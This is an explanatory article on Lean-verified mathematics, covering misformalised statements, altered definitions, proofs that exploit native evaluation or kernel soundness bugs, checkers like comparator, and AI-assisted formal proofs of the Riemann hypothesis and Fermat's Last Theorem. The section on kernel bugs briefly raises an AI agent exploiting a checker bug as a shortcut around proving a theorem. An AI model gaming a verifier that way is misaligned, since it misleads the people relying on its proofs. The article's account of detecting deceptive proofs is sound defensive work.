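| Does it prove the theorem as stated? | The list of axioms and a tool called comparator | An unexpected axiom, or a theorem that differs from the trusted statement |
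| Does it exploit a kernel bug? | Independently written checkers | Another checker rejects the proof |

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* reports a website's check of 26 of its own Lean files against these questions. Six kernels accepted all of them. The newest version of Lean could not compile two of the files, and for eight theorems it listed an axiom not mentioned on the site, although the theorems meant the same as before. Thirteen statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved. This was the most common failure in this small sample, and no kernel could detect it.

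### Proving the wrong statement

Fermat's Last Theorem is about positive whole numbers. Mathematicians often write "natural numbers" instead and expect readers to start from 1. Klowden and Tao consider an AI system that allows zero as well. In Lean, its version could look like this:

```
∀ a b c n : Nat, n > 2 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

The symbol `∀` means "for all". This version is false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$. The system could therefore produce a formally certified disproof of "Fermat's Last Theorem". Each step would be correct, but the disproof would have nothing to do with the theorem that Wiles proved. A faithful version requires $a$ and $b$ to be positive:

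```
∀ a b c n : Nat, a > 0 → b > 0 → n > 2 → a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n
```

Buzzard uses nearly the same false version to illustrate a different mistake, treating a stated claim as a proved one. Lean will compile a definition called `FermatsLastTheorem` that contains this version, because a definition can state a claim without proving it. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* points out that one can also define and name the statement that $2 + 2 = 5$.

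A misformalisation that makes a theorem false is fairly easy to catch, since nobody will manage to prove it and a disproof of a famous theorem would attract attention. One that makes the theorem too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the conditions on a natural number $a$ accidentally included $a < 0$. No natural number is below zero, so the statement would be trivially true and a one-line proof would compile. The essay *Asking the Right Question* (2026) calls a wrong statement with a valid proof worse than no proof at all.

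The same essay argues that checking a translation still takes much less work than checking a proof. That is clearly right for Fermat's Last Theorem, whose statement fits on one line, but it is less reassuring when the statement uses concepts that Mathlib lacks. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another Millennium problem, that depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups in October, and about 5,600 lines of its code contain the essential definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and he thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proves it.

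The theorem says that every finite simple group appears on a certain list. If a faulty definition had left one of the exceptional groups off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it, so the proof is evidence against that kind of mistake. But a definition that wrongly let extra groups onto the list would make the theorem easier to prove, so only a reader is likely to find that mistake.

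Sometimes the code is correct but covers less than people assume. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Buzzard counted around 38 where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in the code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper, so Lean has not confirmed the proof of the conjecture. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything. The code for its December disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture also covers less than the accompanying papers. The conjecture is that a smooth space with the same topology as the four-dimensional sphere must also have the same smooth structure. Lean checked one exception, which is enough to disprove the conjecture, but the six papers assert that there are infinitely many, according to GeekRadar's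 *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

### Altered definitions

Changing a definition can change what a theorem means, even if the theorem's wording stays the same. If the definition of `IsEven` above said `∃ k, n = k`, every number would count as even. A theorem stating `IsEven 3` would then compile, and a reader who looked only at that line would think Lean had proved that 3 is even in the usual sense.

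*What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, by the pseudonymous author Sonny, tests seven small files, most of which appear to prove that $2 + 2 = 5$. Three of the files, which rely on altered definitions or types, passed every automated check, including a separate kernel written in another programming language, because their proofs were valid for the definitions they used. The only way to catch them was to read those definitions.

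The danger grows when many people share a library. Klowden and Tao point out that an attacker could in theory "hack" mathematics by subtly changing a key definition in Mathlib, and that large collaborations may be more exposed to this than the small groups who used to do most mathematics. The change would affect every later theorem that used the definition. Mathlib has some protection because its maintainers review changes and many existing theorems act as tests. For example, the altered `IsEven` would break any proof that 3 is not even. But a change that affected only a few unusual cases might break no existing proofs, and would be much harder to notice.

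For famous problems, it is safest to use a statement that other people have already checked. Mathlib's maintainers have confirmed its statements of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis. For a theorem that Mathlib doesn't state, the Lean community's guidelines require a Lean expert to confirm the translation into Lean.

### Getting the code to compile

Compiling is usually the easiest test, since Lean either finishes or reports an error. The author has to specify which versions of Lean and Mathlib the code uses, because both change often. The compiled files also have to include the one with the main theorem, or Lean may report success without checking it.

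Very large proofs can be hard to compile. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is about 13 million lines long, his computer ran out of memory. He told the company that he could say nothing about the proof until he had seen it compile. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, and the proof compiled. Few mathematicians have access to such a machine, so for the largest proofs most people have to rely on somebody else's report that the code compiled.

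### Tricks that compile

Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that lets an author leave a proof for later. Lean gives a warning where `sorry` appears, but another theorem that relies on the unfinished one can still look complete in the editor. Printing the axioms that theorem depends on reveals the gap, because Lean treats the missing proof as an extra axiom called `sorryAx`.

Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) showed a subtler trick. The security company's proof was a few lines long, and Lean's editor put blue ticks beside it. It used an option that lets Lean run a compiled program and accept the result as an axiom, which is faster than having the kernel work through the calculation. For one function that extracts part of a text, the compiled program didn't match the function's definition. When the starting position was extremely distant,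 the definition gave an empty text, but the program returned the whole text. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and anything follows from a contradiction. The kernel had no bug, and anyone who printed the axioms would have seen a fourth one beside the usual three.

Code can also interfere with Lean while it is compiling, for example by changing how Lean reads a symbol in the theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends a tool called comparator for proofs that might be deceptive, and it puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in that category. Comparator works in four steps:

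1. A person writes the theorem's statement, without a proof, in a trusted "challenge" file.
2. Comparator compiles the submitted code in a sandbox, which keeps it away from the rest of the computer.
3. It exports the finished proof as data.
4. Outside the sandbox, it runs the kernel on this data and checks that the theorem is the one in the challenge file.

The submitted code cannot tamper with the last step because it has stopped running by then. A person still has to read the challenge file and the definitions it uses, but can ignore the rest of the code, which may be thousands of times longer.

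### Bugs in the kernel

If the kernel has a bug, even a proof that compiles and uses only the three standard axioms may be worthless. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, made with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean accepted the disproof, which contained no `sorry`. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition, where the disproof's code had put an invalid expression. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the exploit to a short proof of `False`, from which anyone could prove any statement. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour of the report. According to the release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean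 Language Reference, 2026), the bug could be exploited even through comparator, which then relied on the official kernel unless users added another checker.

Lean users therefore also run other checkers, which apply the same rules with different code. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presented the first complete alternative checker for Lean 4, the current generation of Lean, and it was fast enough to check all of Mathlib. Another checker, nanoda, was written by Chris Bailey in the programming language Rust. The Collatz disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, which had an unrelated bug that Bailey's project had already fixed. Lean4Lean had the same bug as the official kernel because it copied that part of the kernel's design.

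A second checker protects well against accidents, because an honest author is very unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs in a single proof. It protects less well against someone who knows both bugs and designs a proof to exploit them, as the Collatz case shows. AI has made such bugs easier to find. Earlier that July, Patrick Hulin had found another kernel bug with help from GPT-5.6 Sol, although Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) notes that comparator was not vulnerable to it. People have also wondered whether an AI agent might exploit a bug because that is easier than proving the theorem. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026), who works on Lean, writes that he has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

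One answer is to prove that a checker has no such bugs. Since October, Lean has come with four additional checkers, among them Lean4Lean and nanoda. The other two are new, and *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how they work. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's supervision and proved that it is consistent, meaning that it cannot accept a proof of `False`. The proof assumes that a certain set theory is consistent, and Gödel's second incompleteness theorem makes some assumption of this kind unavoidable. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a bug in that kernel could in principle have let a mistake through.

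A correct checker could still give a wrong answer if the software that runs it has a bug. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, and a tool proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same checking method. An error would now have to get past both Lean's own compiler and the Rust compiler. A single command runs all the checkers on a project, and con-leche was one of those used on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November. The main difficulty is size, since one Lean project already has more than 50 million lines and de Moura says the current way of running external checkers does not scale that far.

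### When the written proof is different

OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes result both as an ordinary paper, *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, and as Lean code, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts at about 230,000 lines. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares parts of the two and finds different proofs, so the code is not a translation of the paper in those parts.

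They begin with a school-level example, the true statement that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \geq -1$. They gave ChatGPT a wrong proof based on the factorisation $(x-1)(x+1)^2$ and asked for that argument in Lean. ChatGPT returned a proof that uses the correct factorisation, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. Lean accepted this proof, but it had not checked the argument they supplied.

One of their two Navier–Stokes examples concerns Lemma 8.6 of the paper, which solves an equation that contains a known function $F$. The lemma bounds the first $m$ derivatives of the solution by the first $m + 4$ derivatives of $F$, but the Lean version needs $m + 5$. To see where these numbers come from, write $F$ as a sum of waves, each with a frequency $k$ made of two whole numbers. If $F$ has $m + 4$ bounded derivatives, the wave with frequency $k$ has size at most about $|k|^{-(m+4)}$. Solving the equation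 can multiply this by $|k|$, and taking $m$ derivatives multiplies it by $|k|^m$, which leaves

$$|k|^{m}\cdot|k|\cdot|k|^{-(m+4)} = |k|^{-3}.$$

The sum of these terms over all frequencies is finite, so the $m$ derivatives of the solution are bounded. The Lean proof uses one more derivative of $F$ and gets $|k|^{-4}$, whose sum is also finite. Its lemma is weaker because it assumes more about $F$. Nothing in this example suggests that the paper's bound is wrong, and the weaker lemma was enough for the final theorem.

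In the other example, the paper and the code differ in method as well. Both bound a term involving the pressure, as a step towards showing that two solutions are the same. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the two flows, while the Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The paper cites a theorem from the literature, whereas the code uses an easier special case and compensates with an extra derivative. Bastounis and colleagues say the two bounds are hard to compare.

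Such differences are to be expected, because a person sets the formal statement and the AI system then revises its proof until Lean accepts it. The system may use the written proof as a guide, but Lean does not check whether it did. If the written proof contains a mistake, the system has to depart from it to produce a proof that Lean accepts.

Bastounis and colleagues identify two mismatches between the written proof in a paper of more than 120 pages and its Lean version. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* cites them as disputing whether the formal statement captures the informal one, but their examples concern the proof. They accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong. They conclude that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. They think there may be more mismatches, but these two cannot show how far the proofs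 diverge overall.

They also prove that no algorithm could resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, and that the task is harder than the halting problem. This rules out a perfect translator for all texts, but people or AI systems could still translate a particular paper faithfully.

The Navier–Stokes equations with a suitable smooth force therefore have a solution that breaks down, even if some lines of OpenAI's paper are wrong. This is enough for claim 2, which requires only a correct answer. Mathematicians who want to reuse Lemma 8.6 have to check the paper's own argument or use the weaker version in the code. Claim 1 requires a faithful formal counterpart of every published proof, and OpenAI's paper does not yet have one, even though Lean has checked its main result.

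## Is the Riemann hypothesis solved?

The Riemann hypothesis is still unsolved. Mathematicians have not accepted any proof of it, and Lean has not checked one. If Lean did verify a proof, we would know the hypothesis is true, but number theorists might still need to explain the proof in a form people can follow.

### The zeta function and the primes

The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes a number $s$ and adds up the reciprocals of all the whole numbers raised to the power $s$:

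$$\zeta(s) = \frac{1}{1^s} + \frac{1}{2^s} + \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{4^s} + \cdots$$

When $s$ is greater than 1, the terms shrink fast enough for the sum to have a definite value. Leonhard Euler found in 1734 that $\zeta(2) = \pi^2/6$, which is about 1.645. He also discovered that the same function is a product with one factor for each prime:

$$\zeta(s) = \frac{1}{1-2^{-s}} \times \frac{1}{1-3^{-s}} \times \frac{1}{1-5^{-s}} \times \cdots$$

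The factor for 2 equals $1 + 1/2^s + 1/4^s + 1/8^s + \cdots$, and the other factors expand in the same way. Multiplying them together gives the term $1/n^s$ exactly once for every whole number $n$, because every whole number has exactly one factorisation into primes. The term for 12, for instance, comes from $1/4^s$ in the first factor and $1/3^s$ in the second. *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn* (Dunn, 2026) lets readers switch on one prime at a time and see which whole numbers appear in the product.

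Riemann allowed $s$ to be a complex number, $\sigma + it$, where $\sigma$ is the real part and $i$ is the square root of $-1$. There is only one smooth way to extend the zeta function to all complex numbers except 1. The extended function is zero at $-2, -4, -6$ and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. The real parts of all its other zeros are between 0 and 1 and symmetrical about $\tfrac12$, so a zero with real part 0.3 would come with another with real part 0.7. The Riemann hypothesis is that all these other zeros have real part exactly $\tfrac12$, and so lie on a single line.

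These zeros determine how evenly the primes are spread. Near a large number $t$, about one number in $\ln t$ is prime, so a natural estimate for the number of primes up to $x$ is

$$\mathrm{Li}(x) = \int_2^x \frac{dt}{\ln t}.$$

For $x = 1{,}000{,}000$ the estimate is about 78,627, and the true number of primes is 78,498. Each zero adds a wave to the error that grows roughly like $x^\beta$, where $\beta$ is the zero's real part. If the hypothesis is true, the error therefore grows only slightly faster than $\sqrt{x}$. There are about $10^{38}$ primes below $10^{40}$, and the estimate would match roughly the first 18 digits of the exact count. A zero with real part 0.9 would eventually cause much larger errors.

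### Claude's August attempt and OpenAI's October theorem

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had asked an unreleased version of Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but while trying, it raised the share of zeros proved to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. It offered to write up the result and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and his colleague Ralph Furman checked it, while Claude and another employee, Eric Easley, produced a formal proof in Lean.

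Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* judged that the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than it had been a week earlier. This was fair, since proving that a larger share of the zeros lie on the line does not rule out exceptions. Even a proof that 100% of them do, in the sense of a limit, could leave infinitely many elsewhere, and a single exception would make the hypothesis false.

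One of the 722 papers OpenAI released on 6 October proved that no zero has a real part above $\tfrac78$. Cook (2026) explains in *Consequences of progress toward the Riemann Hypothesis* that this is a quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a theorem that keeps the real parts of all the zeros below some fixed number less than 1. Nobody had proved this for any such number before. When estimating how many primes there are below $10^{40}$, a limit of $\tfrac78$ allows an error of around $10^{35}$, so it guarantees only about the first three digits of the estimate.

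Many applications need only that kind of guarantee. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University says that "the vast majority of consequences of RH already follow from quasi-RH". Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech calls the proof a surprising combination of well-known ideas. OpenAI's model relied partly on techniques that he and Radziwiłł pioneered, which probably helped number theorists work through the argument within two weeks.

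Others also improved the bound that month. *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) summarises the original argument, which first reaches $\tfrac{11}{12}$ and then uses a modified average to reach $\tfrac78$. The paper then lowers the bound further and proves that its final bound is the best its system of comparisons can give. Reaching $\tfrac12$ seems to have needed a different idea.

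### What Alpöge and Claude each contributed

Alpöge released the proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November as Lean code, with a four-page note and no paper. The code also proves the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions resemble the zeta function but have a repeating pattern of numbers on top of the fractions. An example is

$$1 - \frac{1}{3^s} + \frac{1}{5^s} - \frac{1}{7^s} + \cdots,$$

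whose zeros determine how evenly the odd primes divide between those that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 and those that leave 3.

The only account of who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Alpöge made the announcement a day after Anthropic's stock-market debut and denied that this explained the timing. Alpöge says the work took about six weeks, from 6 October to 16 November. He says that he saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting and steered the work towards a similar setting for the primes, and that Claude then supplied much of the technical argument, including parts he had not mastered when he released the code.

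The starting point was a method that Sergei Stepanov had used to prove a version of the Riemann hypothesis for equations over finite number systems. Suppose that such an equation has $N$ solutions in a system with $q$ elements. Stepanov constructed a polynomial of degree $D$ that is zero at every solution, and not just once but $M$ times over, as $(x-2)^3$ is zero three times over at $x = 2$. A polynomial cannot have more zeros than its degree, counting repeats, so

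$$M N \le D, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad N \le \frac{D}{M}.$$

With $M$ around $\sqrt{q}$, this gives a very accurate upper limit on the number of solutions.

Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. Claude suggested imitating the repeats with a chain of theta lifts, an idea Alpöge considers decisive. A theta lift turns a highly symmetric function attached to one group of symmetries into a function attached to another group. For a sum over primes up to $X$, Claude proposed a chain of about $\sqrt{X}$ lifts, with each lift imitating one more repeat.

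Torres cites Quanta Magazine's Konstantin Kakaes, who contrasted this repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The proof is strong evidence of what Claude can do with a number theorist who knows which ideas to pursue, but weaker evidence that Claude could have found the proof alone, especially since the version Anthropic tried in August failed.

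### How the proof works

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into one hard estimate and two fairly standard steps that turn it into the theorem. The estimate concerns sums like

$$G(y) = \sum_{n \le y} \Lambda(n)\left(\frac{y}{n} - 1\right) - y \ln y + (1+\gamma)\,y.$$

Here $\Lambda(n)$ is $\ln p$ if $n$ is a power of a prime $p$, and 0 otherwise, and $\gamma$ is a constant of about 0.577. The sum counts primes and their powers up to $y$, with more weight on the small ones, and the remaining terms subtract the expected total. What is left comes almost entirely from the zeros:

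$$G(y) \approx \ln 2\pi - \sum_{\rho} \frac{y^{\rho}}{\rho(\rho-1)},$$

where $\rho$ runs over the nontrivial zeros. If they all have real part $\tfrac12$, $G(y)$ stays within about $0.046\sqrt{y}$ of $\ln 2\pi$, which is a margin of only 46 when $y$ is a million. A zero with real part 0.6 would add a wave that grows like $y^{0.6}$ and eventually goes far outside this margin.

The proof rules out such a zero in three steps:

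1. **The estimate.** The theta lifts and a great deal of other number theory give an upper limit on certain combinations of sums like $G$. For any small $\varepsilon$, a combination stays below $x^{1/2+9\varepsilon}$ throughout a window from $Y$ to $Y^{3/2}$, and there are such windows arbitrarily far out.
2. **The contradiction.** Suppose there were a zero with real part 0.6. Taking $\varepsilon = 0.01$ makes the limit $x^{0.59}$, which the zero's wave would eventually break. An upper limit is enough because a wave goes up as well as down, and the combinations use positive weights so that the zero cannot cancel out.
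3. **The symmetry.** No zero can therefore lie to the right of $\tfrac12$. Since the zeros are symmetrical, none can lie to the left either.

Lean has separately checked that the last two steps follow from the first. The estimate contains most of the difficulty and most of what people do not yet understand.

### Checking 17 million lines

To count as solved, a problem needs at least a fixed statement, an argument that settles it and a check by someone other than the author. The Riemann hypothesis now has all of these.

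The statement was in Mathlib long before the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they put it there, along with the definitions it needs. In ordinary notation, it says that for every complex number $s$,

$$\zeta(s) = 0,\quad s \ne -2, -4, -6, \dots,\quad s \ne 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Re}(s) = \tfrac12.$$

The statement includes the condition $s \ne 1$ because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib had to give the zeta function an artificial value at 1. The statement was at least twenty months old when the proof appeared, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to suit the proof.

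Mathematicians began to check the code within hours. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files had compiled by the afternoon of 20 November, and that the copy of Mathlib they used was byte-for-byte identical to the official one. The five main theorems, one for the Riemann hypothesis and four for the generalised version, depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Con-leche, the checker with a proof of its own consistency, accepted the whole proof in just over three minutes on a powerful machine. An older version had given no verdict because it did not support one kind of definition in the code.

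*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes a separate check at the University of Waterloo, which finished the next day. Lean's kernel accepted every file. Nanoda, one of the independent kernels, found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations (definitions, theorems and similar items) that the theorems depend on.

That day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed "full confidence" in the proof. It answered all four questions Buzzard had posted on Xena nine days earlier. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof, and two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.

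Volunteers also combined the proof with an existing formalisation to obtain Robin's inequality. For every whole number $n$ above 5,040, it says that the divisors of $n$ add up to less than

$$e^{\gamma}\, n \ln \ln n.$$

Mathematicians already knew that Robin's inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Maier reports that the combined proof passed a full run of comparator, the tool for detecting deceptive proofs. The proof is further evidence that Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis correctly, because Robin's inequality involves neither the zeta function nor complex numbers.

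On 22 November a few checks were still running, including comparator's kernel stages on the original proof. Buzzard was waiting for comparator's result. No check had rejected anything, but some of the slower checks took many hours because the proof was so large.

### The shorter proof

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau of Anthropic, with colleagues and Claude, released a much shorter proof of the same five theorems. Volunteers had already tried to trim the original by deleting code that the final theorems did not use. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that this could have removed only about 8% of the code and that the trimmed version never compiled. Sernau's team rewrote the proof instead.

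| | Original, 20 November | Compact edition, 25 November |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | About 17 million | About 76,000 |
| Files | 175,187 | 794 |
| Time to compile | 21 hours on a high-end server | One to two hours on an ordinary 12-core machine |
| Axioms | The three standard ones | The three standard ones |
| Kernels | Lean's own and at least four others | All six in a single comparator run |

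The comparator run on the compact edition, which Rubinstein reports took five hours, removed the remaining doubt from the first week. It confirmed that the five theorems are exactly the intended ones, and all six kernels accepted their proofs. The Waterloo computers did not allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland repeated the check inside it and got the same result.

The original was so long partly because Mathlib lacks much of the number theory involved. Jay reports that the final argument took up only 6.6% of the original, and that the rest built the necessary tools, many of them well-established mathematics. By a rough conversion from lines to pages, the compact edition would fill fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. Alpöge's prose version, which he decided not to publish, was more than 250,000 pages long. Sernau's team also released an edition for human readers, with explanations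 and about 300,000 lines of code.

### Acceptance

Mathematicians seem to have accepted the result very quickly. By 1 December, *Chipping away at the Extended Riemann Hypothesis* (Cook, 2026) stated that the Riemann hypothesis and its generalised version "were proved at the same time". That day, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre to hear the number theorist Jack Thorne discuss the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Sutherland had earlier put the chance of anything fishy at "approximately zero".

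Mathematicians normally accept a long proof after experts have read it and explained it to others, which took years for Perelman's proof of the Poincaré conjecture. In this case they accepted the theorem because of the checks, although according to Maier nobody, including Alpöge, could then explain the proof from beginning to end.

### Understanding the proof

Several people have started to write explanations. Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide the day after the announcement and a 265-page version the next day, written with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The guide covers only the Riemann zeta function and uses the style of classical number theory. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, together with two other estimates that it proves from published theorems. It reduces the upper bound to thirteen numbered hypotheses but proves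 none of them outright, so it does not prove the bound.

The thirteen hypotheses are gaps in the explanation, but they cast no doubt on the theorem because Lean has checked a complete proof. A reader can follow Rubinstein's route from the upper limit to the Riemann hypothesis, but must read the code to learn why the limit holds.

*The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation based on Sernau's simplification and Rubinstein's guide. It needs an upper bound on an average of sums over certain primes, sampled only at the fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). Holtz simplifies the form of the remaining arithmetic but, like Rubinstein, does not derive the required bound. People now have at least two readable accounts of how an estimate about primes implies the hypothesis, but both leave the hardest arithmetic to the code.

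*On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) covers that arithmetic in more detail, working out in conventional notation how consecutive theta lifts break up into simpler pieces called Fourier coefficients. If specialists confirm that it is as complete as its title suggests, it would fill the main gap in the other two accounts. Confirmation could take a while because few people know all the subjects involved. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and Aaronson, who expects distilling the ideas to take years.

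Alpöge plans to write a proper account and give talks. He also predicted that others would simplify the argument massively, and Sernau's team did so within days, at least for the code. This rapid progress may mean Aaronson's estimate is too pessimistic, but a shorter program is not necessarily easier to understand.

### Using the theorem and its ideas

Mathematicians can use the theorem without understanding its proof. Maier notes that thousands of published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need only this hypothesis or its generalised version for Dirichlet L-functions are now theorems. For example, Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers in 1976 whose guarantee of a correct answer depended on the generalised version.

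Other results need stronger conjectures than the Riemann hypothesis. Cook describes a ladder of conjectures, with the extended Riemann hypothesis on the next rung. It concerns Dedekind zeta functions, which generalise the zeta function from whole numbers to larger number systems. In 1967, Christopher Hooley used the extended hypothesis to derive Artin's conjecture, which implies, for example, that there are infinitely many primes $p$, such as 7, for which the decimal expansion of $1/p$ repeats only after $p - 1$ digits. Alpöge's theorem does not cover the functions that Hooley needed.

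Alpöge expects his method to prove the extended hypothesis too, which would be a good test of whether its ideas work elsewhere. In *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions*, Thorner (2026) already used a prover from the company Axiom Math to show a weaker result, that these functions have no zeros with real part above $1 - \tfrac{1}{6000}$. That paper came out in October and follows a strategy from other recent work, so it is not evidence of how useful the November proof will be.

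### The prize

The Clay Mathematics Institute has not awarded the prize for the Riemann hypothesis. In a statement on 4 December, the institute called the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance", but said it expected the path to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" to be arduous.

The institute's two-year waiting period has not started, because no journal has published the proof. Even if one published it this month, the institute could not award the prize before December 2028. Referees would probably need much longer than that to check a written proof of a thousand pages or more.

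## Could all existing mathematics be formalised, and how soon?

Only a small part of published mathematics exists in formal, machine-checked form. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines and nearly 300,000 theorems, many of them minor lemmas, whereas MathSciNet lists 4.5 million publications. If each publication contained just one new theorem, Mathlib would need 15 times as many theorems as it has now to cover them all.

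Hundreds of mathematicians have contributed to Mathlib since 2017, but people working by hand could never catch up with the literature. Asher (2026), in *Formalize everything, now!*, cites an estimate by the mathematician Jared Duker Lichtman that formalising all known mathematics would take about 10 billion lines of Lean. At Mathlib's average pace so far, writing them would take 36,000 years.

In June 2026, Mayeux proposed formalising everything as a benchmark. Within five months, AI agents had formalised two of the most demanding proofs in the literature, but at the time of his proposal AI seemed unlikely to help much soon. He wrote that AI systems got stuck on the first lines of a randomly chosen paper, and he had to formalise most of his own example, a construction in category theory, by hand. He thought a decisive step would come when people formalised mathematics faster than they published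 it.

### How a large formalisation works

A large project has five main stages, which overlap in practice:

1. Write formal definitions of every concept that the theorem needs and the library lacks.
2. Break the proof into lemmas and record which ones depend on which.
3. Prove the lemmas, with many agents working in parallel.
4. Find another route wherever a lemma turns out to be false or the published argument has a gap.
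5. Merge the results into a shared library, so that later projects can use them.

Agents can work in parallel because each may assume the lemmas its own proof relies on, as long as another agent eventually proves them. But if a lemma is false, an agent can waste hours building on it.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days

Mathematicians expected the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem to take years. Buzzard had a five-year grant of about £934,000 for a project that aimed only to reduce the theorem to results known in the 1980s. On 7 August 2026 a small team at Anthropic set dozens of Claude agents to work on a complete formal proof, and the agents finished on 17 August. The proof is 13 million lines long, more than five times the length of Mathlib.

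Suppose that $a^p + b^p = c^p$ for some positive whole numbers and a prime $p$ of at least 5. One can then write down the elliptic curve

$$y^2 = x(x - a^p)(x + b^p).$$

Wiles's argument shows that this curve must correspond to a modular form, a highly symmetric function. A theorem of Ken Ribet then implies that a certain kind of modular form exists, but no such form does, so the original solution cannot exist either. Each step depends on a large literature that was missing from Mathlib, and the agents had to formalise the parts the argument needed.

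Some earlier attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The successful run used Prove2Me, a platform from the Columbia University group of Tianyi Peng, who also works at Anthropic. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory involved, describes the platform as a single tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. Agents used it to choose what to prove next and to search for results to reuse. People wrote no mathematics or Lean except the one-line statement of the theorem, although Peng occasionally set priorities.

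Other agents usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* gives an example from the last two hours of the run. The agent reviewing a lemma had accepted a step of the form "if $ra = rb$, then $a = b$". This fails on a 12-hour clock, where doubling either 1 or 7 gives 2, and the lemma failed for a similar reason. A second agent objected, and the first then found its mistake.

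The agents were also poor at predicting their own speed. On the morning of the fifth day, their plan allowed one to three weeks for proving the rest of a major theorem by Barry Mazur, but they proved the part they needed that evening.

Prove2Me had checked each theorem separately, so the team recompiled all 29,511 and built the whole proof as one project. Comparator confirmed the final statement, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted the proof.

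The agents produced about six billion tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. At $50 per million, the list price of a comparable model, they would cost $300,000, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. That is about 2.3 cents per line of code. The real cost could be lower, because companies pay less than list price for their own models, or higher, because the estimate leaves out staff, the computers that ran Lean and the text the agents had to read.

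Smaller projects need much less. Anthropic's researchers used three personal subscriptions and took three days to formalise Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes.

### The classification of finite simple groups

A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Doing two in a row always gives a transformation in the collection, and so does reversing one. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, much as primes are for whole numbers. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, in 18 infinite families and 26 exceptions.

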